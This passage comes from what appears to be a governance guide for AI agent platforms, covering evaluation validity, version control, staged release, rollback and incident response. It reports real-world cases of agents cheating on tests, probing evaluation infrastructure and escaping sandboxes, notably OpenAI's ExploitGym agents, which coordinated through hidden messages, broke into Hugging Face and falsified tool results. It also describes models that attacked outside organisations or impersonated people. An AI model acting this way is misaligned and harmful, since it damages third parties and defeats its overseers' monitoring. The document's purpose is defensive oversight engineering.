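Running a faulty test more times doesn't fix it. Zhu and colleagues say a test should have task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. It should also have outcome validity, so that a pass means the agent succeeded. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

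An unsolvable task lowers even a good agent's score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Anthropic then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

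The team can guard against this by writing a reference solution for each task and checking that the grader accepts it. For order 9001, the reference solution is a short program that pays £40, which the grader should accept. A task that an agent never solves in many attempts may also be faulty. Impossible tasks can provoke unwanted behaviour. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model given an accidentally unsolvable task tried to gain access to AISI's evaluation infrastructure and triggered a security alert, though it did no damage.

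Leaked answers can inflate an agent's test scores. Kapoor and Stroebl found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and Anthropic noticed that Claude sometimes benefited from information left over from earlier runs. Public tests can also end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* cites such contamination, along with design faults, as a reason the company stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a more careful setup, in which the working agent can't reach the hidden test data, a separate agent computes the score, and a third inspects every run for attempts to game it. The paper also compares the third agent's judgements with those of people.

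A faulty grader can pass failed work or fail correct work. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of paid software jobs, without completing any of them. The easiest way to find such a fault is to run one agent that does nothing and another that always takes the same action. If an agent that refunds £40 for every request passes half the refund tasks, the tasks are too similar.

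Teams can also tune an agent to a shared test without meaning to. Suppose the refund team tries 20 versions of its instructions, all with a true success rate of 90%, and runs each once on the same 100 tasks. The best will typically score about 95% by luck alone. To avoid this, the platform team can hold back some tasks, test only the product team's chosen version on them, and report only the total score. The product team still learns a little from each score, so the platform team needs to replace the hidden tasks from time to time.

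AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat on at least some of its cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and asking them afterwards didn't reliably reveal it. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read the traces, and acknowledges that the monitor may miss cases. A refund team should look especially closely at successes that took unusually few steps.

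Reading traces can also show that an answer graded as a failure was better than the expected one. In a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but it failed the task because the grader hadn't allowed for this. If the refund agent did the same, the company would have to decide whether it wants its agent to use such gaps.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers. Obvious signs of a test include customers called "Test User 1", orders that all date from the same day and a payment system with "mock" in its name. The team can create test data that follows the patterns of real orders but contains no real names, then run the same 50 tasks with and without these signs. If the agent breaks more rules without them, its ordinary test scores are too high. If the results match, the agent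 may still have recognised both sets as tests, so the team should also compare test traces with traces from real use.

### What each team should do

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing this work and had the most success with a dedicated team that owns the evaluation infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests. A shared platform can divide the work the same way.

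| Platform team | Product team |
|---|---|
| Checks that every reference solution passes and a do-nothing agent fails | Writes the reference solutions |
| Resets the environment and keeps answers out of the agent's reach | Supplies realistic orders, complaints and policies |
| Fixes the settings and computes the intervals | States the claims and what would count as success |
| Supplies hostile text and tool failures that suit many agents | Adds attacks and failures specific to refunds |
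| Searches all traces for cheating | Reads failures and decides disputed cases |

The platform team can tell that a £40 refund went through, but it can't judge whether a customer with a chipped plate should have received £40 or a new plate. If it wrote the test tasks for refunds, it would probably test what is easy to check. A product team that ran all its own validity checks would have a conflict of interest, because it wants the agent to pass.

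When an agent passes a task reliably, Anthropic moves the task into a separate set, which it runs continuously to catch anything a change has broken. The agent should score close to 100% on this set. New, harder tasks then measure improvement.

For version 14, the team's rules and results might be as follows:

| Quality | Rule, written in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The interval on 300 ordinary claims must lie entirely above 85% | 92%, give or take 3 points |
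| Reliability | At least 40 of 50 common requests must succeed eight times out of eight | 43 |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | No attempt to follow them in 300 runs | One attempt, which the gateway blocked |
| Staying within scope | No call outside the task's scope in 300 other runs | None |

Version 14 fails, although it is useful and no money was lost. One harmful attempt in 300 is consistent with a true rate of almost 2%, and the gateway can't block every harmful action the agent has permission to take. Suppose the trace shows that the hostile text was in an error message from the courier's system, and the new instructions told the agent to follow such messages closely. The team can correct the instructions, but it should then test them on new hostile tasks, because a correction may work only on the text that prompted it. If the corrected version passes, it can move to a live trial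 with a small group of users.

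## Versions, staged release and retirement

An agent version is a specific combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, harness and sandbox image. Changing any part creates a new version, because test results for the old combination may no longer hold. The corrected refund agent is therefore version 15, even if the team changed only one sentence of version 14's instructions.

Adding one line to an agent's instructions can make it perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line, added on 16 April 2026, that limited the length of the agent's messages. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The same post describes a fault in the harness, which was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once,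 when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the model could no longer read why it had made its earlier choices. The change that introduced this fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

A new harness can change an agent's results as much as a new model can, and its effect depends on which model it runs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking conduct rules in five harnesses. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, while another model showed no significant difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) likewise found effects only in some pairings of model and harness, and the better harness for one model could be worse for another. A harness upgrade that helped the search agent may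 therefore harm the coding agent if the two use different models.

A version's definition should include permissions because an agent that never deleted a file in testing may have lacked permission to do so. Memory is harder to hold constant because the agent's notes change as it works. The version can specify the starting notes and the rules for adding to them, while the trace of each run records which revision of the notes the agent read.

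### The registry record

On 1 October 2026, the coding agent's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Repairs failing tests in the billing software |
| Owner and deputy | Two named developers in the billing team |
| Risk tier | 2 |
| Version | 22, in full release since 14 September; version 21 is ready as the way back |
| Model | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which retires on 30 November 2026 |
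| Instructions and harness | Instructions 58, harness 4.2 |
| Tools | Edit files, run tests, push a change to a branch |
| Permissions | Read the billing repository and write to one branch per run, until 31 December |
| Memory | Project notes that only this agent can read, starting from copy 9 |
| Sandbox | Pre-approved gVisor configuration, September image, read-only package mirror |
| Evaluation | 88% of 200 repair tasks; no call outside its scope in 300 runs; test configuration 7 |
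| Schedule | A search for unreliable tests every Monday at 06:00 |

People forget to fill in forms after an urgent fix, so the release software should fill in most of the registry fields automatically. The tool gateway can refuse calls from any version that isn't in the registry. A daily comparison between the registry and the traces will then find most remaining errors, such as a run that used a different harness from the one recorded.

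The model field needs an exact identifier. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" without a date is an alias for the latest dated copy of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" always means one fixed model. Anthropic can still change the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling around a fixed model, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

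*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% in three months, with no new version number. The paper proposes automatic checks that block any update that fails a company's standards. These checks can't block a change the provider makes on its own servers, so the platform should also run a few dozen fixed tasks every day and alert the owners if the results shift.

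### Which changes need which tests

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) reruns a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts or the ranking of search results changes, and after major updates to the documents. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) includes tool changes among the reasons to rerun tests. An agent platform should also rerun them when permissions, the harness or the sandbox image changes. In the table, "regression set" means the tasks that the agent already passes reliably.

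| Change | What could go wrong | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| A wording fix on a screen that only people read | The screen fails to load | Ordinary software tests |
| A wording fix in the instructions | The agent does worse on an unrelated task | Regression set, with several runs per task |
| A new tool or tool description | The model picks the wrong tool | Regression set, tasks for that tool, and hostile text in its results |
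| A new harness release | Long runs lose information, or retries repeat an action | Regression set, interrupted runs and a rehearsed stop |
| A new sandbox image | A package is missing, or a network rule has changed | Regression set and isolation checks |
| New documents or memory rules | The agent relies on bad text or shows it to the wrong person | Tasks that need the new text, access checks and hostile text |
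| A new model | Any of the above | The full evaluation, including costs and time limits |
| A new read permission | Confidential data and a way to send it out meet in one agent | The four tier questions again, then scope tests and hostile text |
| A new write permission | A mistake that the gateway used to block now does damage | The four tier questions again, then the full evaluation with tools that fail halfway |

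If a new permission moves the agent into a higher tier, the agent also needs the approval that tier requires. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one request may pass through several model calls, such as a safety check, a search query and the final answer, and that a team has to retest each one when it switches to a new model.

The platform team can keep testing manageable by limiting how often shared parts change. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites research showing that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. Adopting every release for 40 agents would require over 80 rounds of testing a day. A monthly update, with exceptions for security fixes, is more realistic.

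Teams should also avoid releasing several changes together. Claude Code's two faults overlapped with a third change, a lower default for how long the model reasons. The three affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback.

### Four stages of release

A release gate is a condition that a version must meet before it reaches more users or gains more access. For version 15 of the refund agent, which would replace version 13, the stages could be as follows:

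| Stage | What version 15 does | Gate to the next stage | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Works on test orders with no real money | It meets the rules the team wrote in advance | Keep version 13; no customer has noticed anything |
| Shadow run | Receives copies of live requests but can't act | Reviewers find no new serious error where the versions differ | Stop sending copies |
| Small share of live work | Handles 5% of refunds, then 25% | Failures stay below a set number, with no double payments | Send new requests to version 13 and check what version 15 did |
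| Full release | Handles all refunds | Version 13 stays ready until late complaints have had time to arrive | The same, if version 13's model is still available |

In a shadow run, the platform has to block the new version's actions at the gateway. AI Engineer warns that discarding the new version's final answer is too late if one of its tools has already sent a message. Version 15, for example, can look up real orders, but its refund tool only records what it would have paid.

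*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for this stage, the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[g₁₃(x) ≠ g₁₅(x)]

Here x is a request, and g₁₃ and g₁₅ are the outcomes the two versions choose, such as paying, declining or asking a person. Suppose they differ on 60 of 2,000 requests over five days, or 3%. At five minutes per pair, the team can read those 60 pairs in five hours instead of reading all 2,000. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so the team should also run version 13 twice on the same requests. If those two runs differ on 2% of requests, most of the 3% may have nothing to do with the new version. The measure also doesn't count a change from £40 to £45 if both outcomes are recorded as "paying", so the refund team should include the amount in the outcome.

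Only live work tests how customers react and how the agent handles the steps after its first payment. In a shadow run that payment is simulated, so the agent works with simulated results from then on.

### Telling a 2% failure rate from 0.5%

Suppose version 13 fails in 0.5% of live refunds and version 15, unknown to the team, fails in 2%. At 400 refunds a day, fully releasing version 15 would raise failures from two a day to eight.

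If the new version fails in 2% of runs and the old one in 0.5%, the team should expect 2 failures in 100 trial runs instead of 0.5. That difference is hard to detect, because the worse version has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of no failures at all, and a version as good as the old one has a 9% chance of two or more. In 1,000 runs, the team should expect 20 failures instead of 5. If it stops the release at 11 or more failures, it will wrongly reject an equally good version about 1% of the time and miss the worse one about as often.

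The first 100 runs can still reveal a very unreliable version. A version that fails 10% of the time will almost certainly fail at least three of them, while one that fails 0.5% of the time has only about a 1% chance of doing so. The refund team could therefore send 5% of refunds to version 15 for five days, which gives 100 runs, and stop if three fail. It could then send 25% for ten days, which gives 1,000 runs, and stop if 11 fail.

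One failure in the first 100 runs shouldn't count as a pass for the whole release. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives its tests a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such results. It also checks the evidence after each run and stops testing once the evidence is strong enough, which it reports saves 78% of trials. If a team instead looks at the count every day and stops when it likes the answer, the error rates calculated above no longer apply.

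These calculations assume that failures are independent, but one outage at the courier could cause a dozen failures in an afternoon. Version 13 handles the other refunds during the trial, so the team can check whether its failures rose at the same time. The platform should assign orders to version 15 at random, since a trial on easy claims would make it look more reliable than it is. The team must also count failures that nobody has reported yet. If customers take two weeks to complain about a wrong refund, a clerk should check a sample of payments straight away.

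### What a rollback can't restore

Sending new refunds back to version 13 takes perhaps a minute, but it doesn't recover money that version 15 has paid or recall messages it has sent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly undoing an action: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the result. A refund fails the last two because the money is in the customer's account. The three conditions are useful without the paper's classification of tools, which is still a draft. A coauthor who reviewed 148 of its labels with AI assistance agreed with only 75.

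Suppose version 15 made 20 mistakes in 1,000 refunds: 12 customers got too much, five got too little, and three got nothing when they should have been paid. The team can find all 1,000 refunds by searching the traces for the version number. It can apologise to the eight customers who are owed money and pay them, but it must either ask the other 12 to return the excess or accept the loss. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions a later action can compensate for, and requiring explicit authorisation for the rest. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

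Restoring data can do damage too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased other people's later edits. Restoring last night's customer database to remove an agent's wrong addresses would also erase correct addresses entered today. It is safer to reverse the agent's changes one by one and have a person check any record that someone has edited since.

The agent's notes need the same care, because version 13 may otherwise rely on something false that version 15 wrote. Returning to an older version should leave current permissions unchanged. If the company withdrew a permission last week, the rollback must not restore it.

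### When a provider retires a model

Model providers set the deadlines for some changes. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic notified developers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available ones but may give only about two weeks for previews.

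If the refund agent also used Sonnet 4.5, a week of offline tests, five days of shadow runs and 15 days of live trials would take 27 of the 61 days. If the first attempt failed and the team had to repeat all three stages, the two attempts would take 54 days, so the team would have to begin within a week of the notice. Version 13 can't run after 30 November. If the new version fails after that, the team must switch to another tested version on an active model or have clerks pay refunds by hand.

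Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to open-source applications on GitHub and estimated that 82% of migrations came after the old model had shut down. Two researchers labelled a sample and classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as production repairs and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Longer notice seemed to help, as only about 13% of migrations were late after OpenAI gave a year's notice for one interface. Software that makes it easy to switch providers reduced the work but didn't make developers migrate earlier.

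Changing the model's name is often not enough to migrate to a new model. Anthropic's newer models, for example, reject requests that set the temperature to anything but the default. Kim found that agents needed a median of 63 added lines across five files, compared with six lines across two files for simpler applications. About 8% of genuine migrations involved failures that the application had hidden. One program that identified breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling replaced the failure with a fixed answer. The harness should report a missing model as an error and stop the run.

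The platform can track these deadlines automatically. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key. A nightly check can compare both with the registry and warn the owners. The registry also needs entries for agents in purchased software. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of that automation service that workflows still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after that date would fail.

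Providers also withdraw tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its Agent Builder, its stored prompts and its hosted evaluation service, so a platform should keep its own copies of every agent's instructions and tests.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model changes and reinstating it only after new tests. This is sensible for an unannounced change. With two months' notice, however, the team can test the new model while the old one is still running, so the clerks don't face a backlog caused by a suspension.

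### Owners who leave and permissions that expire

An agent keeps running when its owner leaves, so the company's staff directory should alert the registry as soon as an owner's account closes. The deputy, or the owner's manager if a Tier 1 agent has no deputy, takes over for 30 days. Before being registered, the new permanent owner should show that she can stop the agent. If nobody takes the agent on, the platform team shuts it down the same way as the unclaimed agents in the first inventory.

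Kim found that retirement notices can go to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor. Several developers learned that a model had been retired only when a request failed. Provider accounts should therefore belong to the company and use a contact address that the platform team checks.

Permissions need end dates because owners rarely ask to have them removed. A write permission might last 90 days and a read permission a year. Two weeks before a permission expires, the platform shows the owner how often the agent has used it. If a coding agent hasn't used its access to an old repository since spring, the owner can let that permission lapse. If the agent needs the access for an annual job, the owner has to explain the exception. End dates should also fall throughout the year, or 40 agents could lose access on the same morning.

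When a permission lapses, the gateway should refuse the call and tell the owner why. It must check the expiry date when a job runs, not when someone queues it.

### Retiring an agent

Suppose the company replaces its refund agent with one from another supplier. Switching off the harness would leave behind working keys, a nightly schedule and a store of customers' details. The owner and the platform team can remove them in this order:

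1. Announce the date, and search the traces for people, programs and other agents that still use the refund agent. The search should cover its longest cycle.
2. Remove its schedules and refuse new requests.
3. Let current runs finish, then settle any half-finished refunds.
4. Cancel its credentials in every system, including keys that outside services hold and rights it passed to other agents.
5. Delete its memory, saved sandboxes and cached files, unless the law or an investigation requires the company to keep them.
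6. Mark the registry entry as retired and keep it for as long as the traces, so that investigators can still tell which agent made an old payment.

Cancelling the credentials first could interrupt a refund after the payment but before the order is updated. Removing the schedule last would make the nightly job fail, and an engineer trying to fix it might issue a new key. In an emergency, the credentials should still be cancelled first.

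An agent that replaces a retired one needs a new identity, even if it keeps the same name. A forgotten system may still accept the old identity, and a new agent that reused it would gain access nobody had approved. The new agent also shouldn't inherit the old agent's notes unless someone has checked them for errors and hostile instructions.

After one full cycle, the platform team should try the old credentials and search the gateway's log for refused calls from the retired agent. A call at two in the morning would mean a copy of the nightly schedule is still running.

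## When a shared component fails

A staged release limits the damage from a bad version of one agent, but a fault in the tool gateway or the package mirror can affect all 40 agents at once. OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026, when agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around the same time, several AI companies learned that their models had reached real organisations from test environments that an outside supplier had built.

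### One package service and one credential

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access and got their software packages from an internal mirror. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads used this one package service with the same credential. The service itself could reach the internet, so every sandbox that used it depended on it for isolation.

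| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service | OpenAI discovered this only later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
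| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt service came into use | OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI didn't detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect it |
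| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI recognised the link and told Hugging Face |

The agents got past the isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production workers, programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

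The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a chance to stop the evaluation two weeks before the attack. The responders traced the alert to the evaluation and saw that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice to continue. A hacking test should produce activity that looks like an attack, so knowing the source may have made the activity seem harmless. The responders needed to ask whether the agents were staying within the test's limits.

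The warnings also reached different people. An internal team saw them in May and responders saw them in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were. A platform team can reduce this risk by keeping one incident history for each shared component, so that anyone handling a strange event can read about earlier ones.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI addressed the flaw it had found by removing the shared credential from new workloads and restricting the requests that agents could make to the package service. But the evaluations still used the same service, and agents found another way out within about a day of restarting.

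Broken tasks contributed too. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange when it let them reason for longer. A team should therefore strengthen the isolation before raising an agent's token limit to find out how much damage the agent could do.

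An ordinary agent can also face an impossible task, for example if a clerk asks it to refund an order that it can't look up. The harness should let the agent report that it can't do the task, and the team should count that report as a correct result.

### What METR found

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

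METR agrees with OpenAI that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating. The two accounts differ on other points:

| Question | OpenAI's account | METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | They were looking for solutions to their tasks | They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked |
| How many tasks were broken? | No model had solved 22% | The test's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible |
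| Did agents falsify records? | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use | About 7% of the transcripts contain some falsified tool results |

The disagreement over motive affects the remedy, because OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding the answers if the agents had only wanted answers. But METR found that the agents could already work out the expected answers. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Removing the impossible tasks might therefore have removed the motive, but hiding the answers better would not have.

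The two figures for broken tasks may both be right. If the scoring program accepted a correct answer regardless of how the agent got it, it could have counted some impossible tasks as solved.

The accounts of the records are harder to reconcile, but METR's seems stronger because it describes a specific transcript in which the recorded result didn't match the command. All the falsifications it found were small tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A compromised sandbox can send false results to the harness, which then records them as received, so storing traces outside the sandbox isn't enough. This gives platform teams another reason to check the outcome of a run in the system that the agent changed.

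METR's investigation has large gaps. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, response and planned remedies. The account of the decision on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and might have misled it. It has called for deeper investigations after such incidents, including into whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects such investigations to take weeks or months.

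### One supplier for several companies

The incidents Anthropic found in its old transcripts all happened during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes the first three, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In the most serious, four runs attacked the same company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

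Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out to reach it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

Statements from the companies involved show that other customers had the same problem:

- Anthropic names Irregular as the supplier in its first three incidents, and says the same supplier built the fourth test.
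- OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July that OpenAI models had reached the public internet from a misconfigured test. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack.
- For Meta, the link comes from Irregular. One of its spokespeople said the Meta incident arose from the issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026).
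- Google disclosed a case later. Irregular's own account doesn't name its customers, so it can't confirm whether Google's case involved the same supplier.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular had invented a company name for the target without noticing that it matched a real web address, and some models attacked the real site. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's first three incidents happened in three different scenarios. All three had an open internet connection, and Irregular also says that most of the issues came from its controls on internet access.

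The misunderstanding also weakened a second protection, the model's own judgement, because Anthropic's instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. One model did stop after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A company therefore shouldn't count on a model to notice that its sandbox has internet access.

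These failures were rare enough for ordinary checks to miss. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, reading 500 randomly chosen transcripts would give about a 5% chance of finding at least one. Testing the network connection before the first run would have taken far less work than reading transcripts.

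AISI's incident in the same period had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, which EDRM republished. In the most serious episode, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence open-source software maintainers. AISI said that the attempts failed, that it found no real-world harm, and that no model escaped its sandbox. Even a perfect check of the sandbox would not have prevented the incident, because the internet connection was intentional. Controlling agents with this kind of access depends on the scope limits and live monitoring that Anthropic now asks evaluators to use.

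### Why several layers can fail together

Suppose two layers protect customers' money from a misdirected refund agent, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If both layers read their limits from one settings file, and a wrong entry in it disables both 0.5% of the time, they fail together slightly more than 0.5% of the time. That is about 50 times the rate in the first calculation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal it, since each could still work 99% of the time.

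Adding a third layer that reads the same file would hardly help, because the wrong entry would disable it too. A third layer that doesn't depend on the file and also fails 1% of the time would reduce the combined failure rate to about 0.005%. So before adding another layer, a platform team should find out what the existing ones have in common. It might be a login, a machine, a supplier or an assumption that nobody has checked.

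For the refund agent, the results could look like this:

| What fails | Protections that fail with it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The settings file with the refund limits | The checks in the library and the gateway | A daily limit that the finance team sets at the payment provider |
| The gateway, because someone has taken control of it | Refund limits, task scopes and approvals | The payment provider's limit, and an administrator outside the platform who can cancel the gateway's key |
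| The company's login service | New tokens, approvals and staff access to the stop command | An emergency stop with its own login |
| The model, if the agent and its monitor both use it | The agent's judgement and the monitor's | The gateway's fixed rules |

The team can check each row by disabling its component on a test copy and attempting a forbidden refund. If the refund goes through, that row's entry in the last column is wrong.

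OpenAI has redesigned its research sandboxes along these lines. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI first blocked the sandboxes' access to the package service, then removed the service from that environment.

Tests of dangerous abilities need these independent layers more than ordinary use does, because testers deliberately switch some protections off. The agents in July ran without OpenAI's production harness and instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that these could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

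### Forty separate systems or one better one

Teams can avoid a shared failure by sharing no components. Suppose each of the 40 agents has its own controls, with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. A well-staffed shared platform might reduce that chance to 0.5%, but its failure would affect every agent.

| | 40 separate systems | One shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents affected per year | 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 | 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 |
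| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all 40 fail together | Almost zero, if failures are independent | 0.5% |

If a failure costs £10,000 for each agent it affects, failures cost an average of £8,000 a year with separate systems and £2,000 with the shared platform. But a failure of all 40 agents could cost more than 40 times as much as a failure of one. Clerks can take over from one broken agent, but the company may not have enough staff to replace 40 at once. In this example, failures cost less on average with the shared platform if a complete failure costs less than £1.6 million, which is four times the cost of 40 single failures. A company that couldn't survive a complete failure might still prefer separate systems.

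The comparison probably favors the separate systems too much. Their failures wouldn't be fully independent, since the 12 teams would use many of the same open-source packages and perhaps the same model provider. A small team might also take months to notice a failure. But the 0.5% could be too low, because a platform that controls 40 agents is a more attractive target than any single agent.

A company can partly avoid this choice by running several copies of the shared components. The platform team could run four gateways, each with its own credentials and serving ten agents. A stolen credential or an overload would then affect ten agents instead of 40. All four would have the same software flaws, but the team could install each update on one gateway first and wait a few days before updating the rest. If the seven Tier 3 agents had a gateway to themselves, a fault in a gateway used by low-risk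 agents would be less likely to affect payments.

Using an outside supplier doesn't remove the problem. Irregular's customers were separate companies with their own security teams, but one supplier's mistake affected several of them. A company should include its suppliers when it lists what its layers have in common.

### Severity levels and the 30-minute rule

A platform team should decide before an incident who has the authority to stop work, because people will have different incentives during one. The product team wants its results, and a test supplier may have a deadline. Irregular, for example, says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

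OpenAI is writing severity levels that say which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. It also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. A simpler scheme could serve the invented organisation:

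| Level | Example | Who may order a stop | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a control worked | The gateway refuses a refund outside the agent's task | The agent's owner or deputy | Next working day |
| 2: a control failed, with effects only inside the company | The coding agent's sandbox reaches the payment database | Any engineer on call | 30 minutes |
| 3: an agent harmed an outsider, or someone has compromised a shared component | An agent uses another company's credentials | Any engineer on call | Stop first, then investigate |

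Repeated warnings about one shared component should raise the alert level, even if each warning seems minor. Under such a rule, the activity that OpenAI's staff saw in May would have raised the level of the 27 June alert.

The engineer on call shouldn't need a manager's permission to stop work, or fear blame if the stop proves unnecessary. If a shared component may be compromised, the order to stop has to cover every agent that uses it.

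OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

This rule makes stopping the default. On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines. A pause after 30 minutes would probably have prevented this.

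However, the rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the responders thought they understood the alert. To cover such cases, a company has to define a false alert. An alert should count as false only if the activity didn't happen or was within the agent's written scope, not just because it came from a test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but an earlier alarm would have helped only if the people on call had acted on it.

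Pausing the refund agent for two hours delays about 33 refunds, if its 400 daily refunds are spread evenly over 24 hours. Clerks can pay the urgent ones by hand, and most customers would rather wait two hours than have their details stolen. If the alerts are usually false, the team should improve the monitor instead of extending the deadline.

### Telling the organisations affected

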